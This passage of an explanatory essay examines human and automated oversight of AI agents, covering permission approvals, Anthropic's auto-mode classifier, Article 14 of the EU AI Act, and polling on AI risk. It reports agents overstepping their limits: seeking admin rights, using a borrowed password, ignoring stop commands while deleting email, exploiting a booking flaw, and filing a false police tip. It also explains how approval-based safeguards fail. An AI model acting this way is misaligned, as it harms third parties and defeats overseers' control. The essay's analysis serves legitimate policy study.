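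More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that many users have greatly loosened the controls. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically anything.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users say yes 97% of the time. This is much higher than the approval rates in Yan's experiment, but most of the requests are probably routine commands that the task needs. Users reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan for being wrong, too cautious or too expensive as well as for going too far, so this rate doesn't measure how often they catch overreach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a description of what the agent is going to do than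 with a long series of separate requests. If the same is true outside software, the parent would be more likely to notice the payment account in a plan for the whole sale than in the thirtieth permission request.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action, lets safe ones through and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. In the study where human testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the second system blocked 89%.

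This gives customers a more autonomous agent without necessarily increasing overreach. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up access for reading billing information. Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. In the school sale, a similar check could let the agent write to parents all afternoon without asking but still block its request for administrator rights.

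The evidence that auto mode reduces harm in real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that interrupting customers less is safe. Its marketing still suggests that it expects customers to value limits as well as speed, because it advertises both that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes and that the agent is less likely to do something they didn't want.

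### When somebody else pays

Customers have good reason to reject an agent that deletes their files, but less reason to reject one that helps them by harming a stranger, even if they understand exactly what it does.

In the earlier example of the office password, the parent gains £75 on average and other people lose £195, after allowing for the 1% chance of a data breach. If two agents cost the same and only one would use the password, she is better off choosing that one, although everyone together is £120 worse off.

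Customer reviews probably wouldn't reveal the problem. If 1,000 parents made the same choice, about 990 would have a successful sale and no breach, and most of them could honestly give the agent five stars. The ten schools with a breach would suffer nearly all the harm, but they don't rate the agent. A company that trained its next agent on those reviews would be rewarding the use of the password, even though nobody had been misled about the agent's competence.

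Many buyers would refuse on moral grounds, but experiments on cheating suggest that this restraint weakens when people can hand over the task in vague terms. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the number they reported after rolling a die, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they could instead give an AI a general goal between accuracy and profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

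People cheated less when they had to write explicit rules for the AI, and so would have had to spell out the lie. Giving an agent a broad goal, such as "get me into the class" or "make the sale a success", lets people benefit from dishonesty without quite asking for it. Andrew Bird says he never meant to take anyone's place at the gym, but a customer who did mean to could type the same request.

The comparison is limited because the die-roll participants knew that choosing profit would probably produce a false report, while the parent may have no idea that her request could lead to a borrowed password. The experiments also paid people small sums at a research team's expense, and participants might behave better if the money came from their child's school. The experiments do show that some people will use an AI's freedom to get something they would be ashamed to take themselves.

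Businesses may demand tighter limits than individuals because they are more likely to pay for the damage an agent causes. An employer whose agent leaks customer data can face lawsuits and lose contracts, so it has reason to restrict what its staff's agents can do. Claude Code lets organisations add actions that auto mode must always block, even when an employee asks for them. But this incentive protects outsiders only to the extent that harming them also costs the employer money. For example, a company whose agent quietly takes every free appointment at a public clinic for its own staff might never pay anything for it.

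## What does this mean for the politics of AI oversight?

People can check AI agents in two ways. As users, they can watch what an agent does and refuse what they don't want. As voters, they can demand that others, such as regulators, courts or independent testers, do the checking. Mistaking an agent's overreach for skill would weaken the first check. The effect on the second is less obvious, because someone can let her own agent do too much and still vote for strict rules on the companies that make agents.

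### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, relies partly on the first check. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

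Lawmakers expected that overseers might defer to the AI, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. In Wu and colleagues' study, nearly all participants shared unnecessary data despite a warning at every decision.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. A separate article tells the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the company that builds the system must either include oversight measures or specify some for the deployer to adopt, but that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to adopt them. McClune (2026), in *the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer should be, and that many companies give the job to staff they laid off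 and rehired as contractors.

Article 14 also fits agents poorly. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, an automatic shutdown works only if somebody can predict what should trigger it, and undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. The agent could not return the gym's booking system to such a state, so the stranger stayed off the waiting list.

Most household agents probably fall outside the rule. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and a school fundraising sale is none of these. Even specialists find the boundary hard to draw. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

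No company has to comply with Article 14 yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment delayed the rules without fixing the law, though her objection is that the Act demands too much.

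### Why a user's approval is a weak safeguard

For human approval to stop an unwanted action, the person has to see the action, recognise that it goes beyond the task and be willing to refuse it, and the agent has to obey. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, oversight would stop only about 41% of unwanted actions.

The earlier experiments found failures at the first three steps. People missed hidden defects in an agent's code, approved requests that broke their own restrictions because the screen left out key facts, and, in Yan's simulation, approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The fourth step can fail even for an expert. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

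Asking people to approve more of an AI system's actions can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that needs a reviewer's approval for five actions and one that needs it for hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is used to clicking "approve" and lets a malicious action through.

As their attention faded, Anthropic's testers went from blocking about 17% of dangerous commands to about 5%. Suppose a filter asked people about so few commands that they stayed as alert as they were at the start. By a rough calculation, it would stop more dangerous commands than asking about every command does late in a long session, as long as it flagged more than about 29% of the dangerous ones (5 divided by 17). But even a filter that flagged every dangerous command would stop only about 17% of them if it left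 every decision to people like these.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites and apps containing manipulative designs, such as consent boxes already ticked. Human-agent teams remained vulnerable to these designs, and supervising sometimes narrowed people's attention so much that it created new risks. The paper also warns that if nobody settles liability in advance, responsibility falls on end users, who are least able to manage the risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes a similar point, citing a legal analysis of Article 14 in which the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures she could not realistically have prevented.

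In the school sale, the parent might click "yes" to a request to "invite all families". If a data breach followed, the agent's maker could defend itself by pointing to her approval, even though the request never mentioned the password and her approval did little to protect the families.

### Better screens and safer defaults

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are design faults. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved less than half as many forbidden requests when the screen explained what the action would do. If companies had to provide such explanations, users might be a much better check.

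Other evidence is less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could even do harm if it led people to check less the next time. The two results may differ because Hossain and colleagues' screen supplied the one fact needed to decide, while people checking an agent's answers had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

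Safer defaults rely less on people paying attention. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer steps that people can undo, such as writing a draft, doing a trial run or moving a file to the recycle bin. High-impact actions would generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that designers choose a form of oversight for each type of sensitive action, including payments, deletions, use of credentials, changes to permissions and messages to other people. With defaults like these, the students' agent would have saved the email to the professor as a draft, which is roughly what most of the students had wanted.

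*AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that an agent should continue work that doesn't depend on the action awaiting approval. Otherwise, organisations that find the delays expensive will be tempted to cut back on oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. This would help in the case of the office password, which the agent was able to use but hadn't been told to.

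Defaults work only if software can tell which actions are sensitive. Yan tested an AI model that labelled tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its full set of labels matched the human reviewers' for 69, and it got the main action right for 90. Yan had included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the figures may be lower than in ordinary use. Still, a system that labels reading email as harmless could let the agent collect the password before any rule about credentials applied.

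The reply also gives up part of the original idea, because a company's software does the checking instead of the user. Anthropic's automatic checker caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, but someone has to decide what the software blocks and test whether it works. That job falls to companies or governments, and what governments do depends partly on voters.

### Strong support, low priority

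Most Americans tell pollsters they want strict rules for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the Bryson Gillette survey, in which 73% supported robust regulation and 12% opposed it. The sponsor campaigns for such rules, and respondents had just read about superhuman AI, so the true margin may be smaller. But the survey would have to overstate the margin by 61 points for the public to be evenly split.

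The same public gives AI little priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. "Don't care" is too strong, because someone who struggles to pay the rent can still care about AI as a third issue. But politicians have less reason to act on an opinion that doesn't decide votes.

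In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) centre their argument on *salience*, an issue's rank among public concerns. They argue that when salience is low, officials and organised interests settle policy among themselves, and that the technology industry is better organised than its critics. They conclude that campaigners should raise the salience of AI, and that warning about extinction is a poor way to do it.

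The paper gives three psychological reasons for people's reactions to AI. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has shown directly that they explain reactions to AI.

The message test is better evidence. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the US compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, prevents people from rating everything as important.

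Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Because each theme's score depended on three sentences, one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the mental health average.

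The test measured which messages people found more compelling. It didn't measure whether they acted on them, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests. All four authors work for organisations that campaign, advise on public affairs or promote AI governance, and have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

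None of the 18 messages seems to have focused on an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Campaigners could make overreach concrete and personal, like the messages about jobs and children ("Your assistant emailed your boss without asking"), or abstract, like those about extinction ("The agent sought resources it didn't need"). The personal version might get people's attention, but they could demand a better product rather than a regulator.

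### Why some people rejected the warning in 2023

An older study helps to show whether people dismiss the danger because AI impresses them. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of the 31% who disagreed.

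| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

*Selected themes from Rethink Priorities. One person could mention several.*

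The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was priority, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect, though the statement prompted this answer by comparing AI to nuclear war. Among those who disagreed, younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

Few people seem to have been won over by AI's abilities, and more thought it wasn't good enough to be dangerous. One wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". For people who reason this way, evidence of competence should raise concern, whereas the hypothesis was that it would lower it.

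People who believe that humans will keep control come closer to missing a warning, and agents that ignore instructions are evidence against that belief. But only 8.8% of the people who disagreed mentioned it, or about 3% of the whole sample. More people may have believed it, because respondents gave whatever reason came to mind. The study also predates today's agents, and an objection based on Siri in 2023 may be much weaker now.

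### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on other people's systems during tests. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A senior safety researcher then estimated that there was a more than one in ten chance of AI killing everyone within ten years.

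These warnings drew coverage from CBS, the BBC, the Guardian and Axios (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had said much the same before without getting such a response. This counts somewhat against Trippenbach and colleagues' pessimism about extinction warnings. But some of the attention may have come from the concrete story of a person giving up a job, and attention can fade quickly. The 2023 statement also got plenty of coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

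It is harder to tell whether people changed their minds. Two polls before September and two in September included questions about AI and human survival.

| Date | Poll | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov, 1,770 adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely |
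| Mid-September 2026 | US poll | Whether AI could end humanity | 63% fear it could |
| 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concern about a possible threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

*Figures from SmarterArticles, Jain, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).*

The first and third polls suggest a rise of 10 points, and the second and fourth suggest a rise of 46. Neither figure means much, because the pollsters worded their questions so differently. The two earlier polls also differ by 26 points, though no comparable wave of warnings came between them. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from September. Its headline implies that opinion has changed, which a single poll can't show, and that most Americans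 are terrified, though someone can believe AI might destroy humanity without being terrified.

Opinion was already moving before the resignations. In 2025, YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March. Gallup found that Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026. Even a real increase in September could therefore partly reflect this existing trend.

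The autumn polls show what people wanted once the warnings were widely known. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten wanted humans to keep control of AI. Respondents had little confidence in either main party to manage it, which makes it harder for voters to express this wish at an election.

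Since September, nobody seems to have repeated The Argument's question about people's top two issues. The events of 2026 clearly drew attention to AI and may have raised concern about it, but there is no good evidence yet that they made it a voting issue.

### What officials did

Officials treated the incidents as warnings, though they disagreed about who should respond. The day after the gym story appeared in Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about it. ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a human review and approve their actions, especially when those actions might affect other people. It also told organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit their weaknesses.

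The advice to users is sensible but has the weaknesses of Article 14. Andrew Bird was already in the loop, in that he was giving the agent instructions one at a time. He needed a chance to object after the agent found the flaw and before it tested the flaw on a stranger's booking. The advice to organisations would have protected the stranger whatever Bird did.

In July 2026, during a period of testing and internal use at Anthropic, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) cover the case. The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of this and similar incidents minimal. But the police in Philadelphia blamed Anthropic and called the two-month delay in detecting and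 reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The police had never agreed to deal with an agent, so no permission screen could have protected them. Their complaint points towards a duty to monitor agents and report incidents quickly. After agents took unauthorised actions in a British government test, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He is wary of passing a law after every incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with failures in testing. For agents in general use, he sees "no choice but to develop a system of accountability".

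The EU has the most formal powers. From 2 August 2026, days after news that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company, it could demand access to the most advanced models. The unit that evaluates them had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In November, two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics issued a joint statement, which the Commission called an unusual step. The advisers argued that traditional guard rails were no longer enough. They called for "meaningful human oversight", but also for independent capacity to evaluate models and stronger safeguards for AI that is highly autonomous or hard to reverse, according to a summary in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026).

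### Is the public the obstacle?

In polls, large majorities want AI regulated, including many people who use AI and like it. In the Yahoo News and YouGov survey, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, while most respondents thought AI would probably escape human control. These results give little support to the idea that people might mistake overreach for skill and so see no need for outside checks, which would leave politicians little reason to impose any.

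The rival view is that the public already favours regulation, but low salience lets industry and officials decide. This view fits the American polls better, but the polls show that AI was a low priority in mid-2026, not that industry has blocked the rules voters want. Trippenbach and colleagues base that second claim partly on a comparison with the cryptocurrency industry, which lobbied successfully in the US, and on new political funds that aim to elect legislators who oppose AI regulation. In Europe, supporters of the delay to the high-risk rules cited competitiveness and the need to cut burdens, but the missing standards were also a practical problem. Neither explanation requires the public to admire overreach.

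Misjudging overreach could still weaken oversight once rules affect products that people use. Someone may support regulation in a poll but object when her agent has to stop and ask before every payment. The 86% who want independent standards did not have to choose between a stricter agent and a more convenient one. If users who had never noticed any harm complained about the stricter agent, companies could cite those complaints when lobbying for looser rules. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

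The kind of rule voters demand also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over harm to children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the anger could lead only to age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about an agent that borrows a school's password. Liability could help even if the parent never noticed the agent borrowing the password, because a company that had to pay for the breach would have a reason to prevent it. The EU had proposed a directive to make AI harms easier to prove in court, but according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has not planned a replacement.
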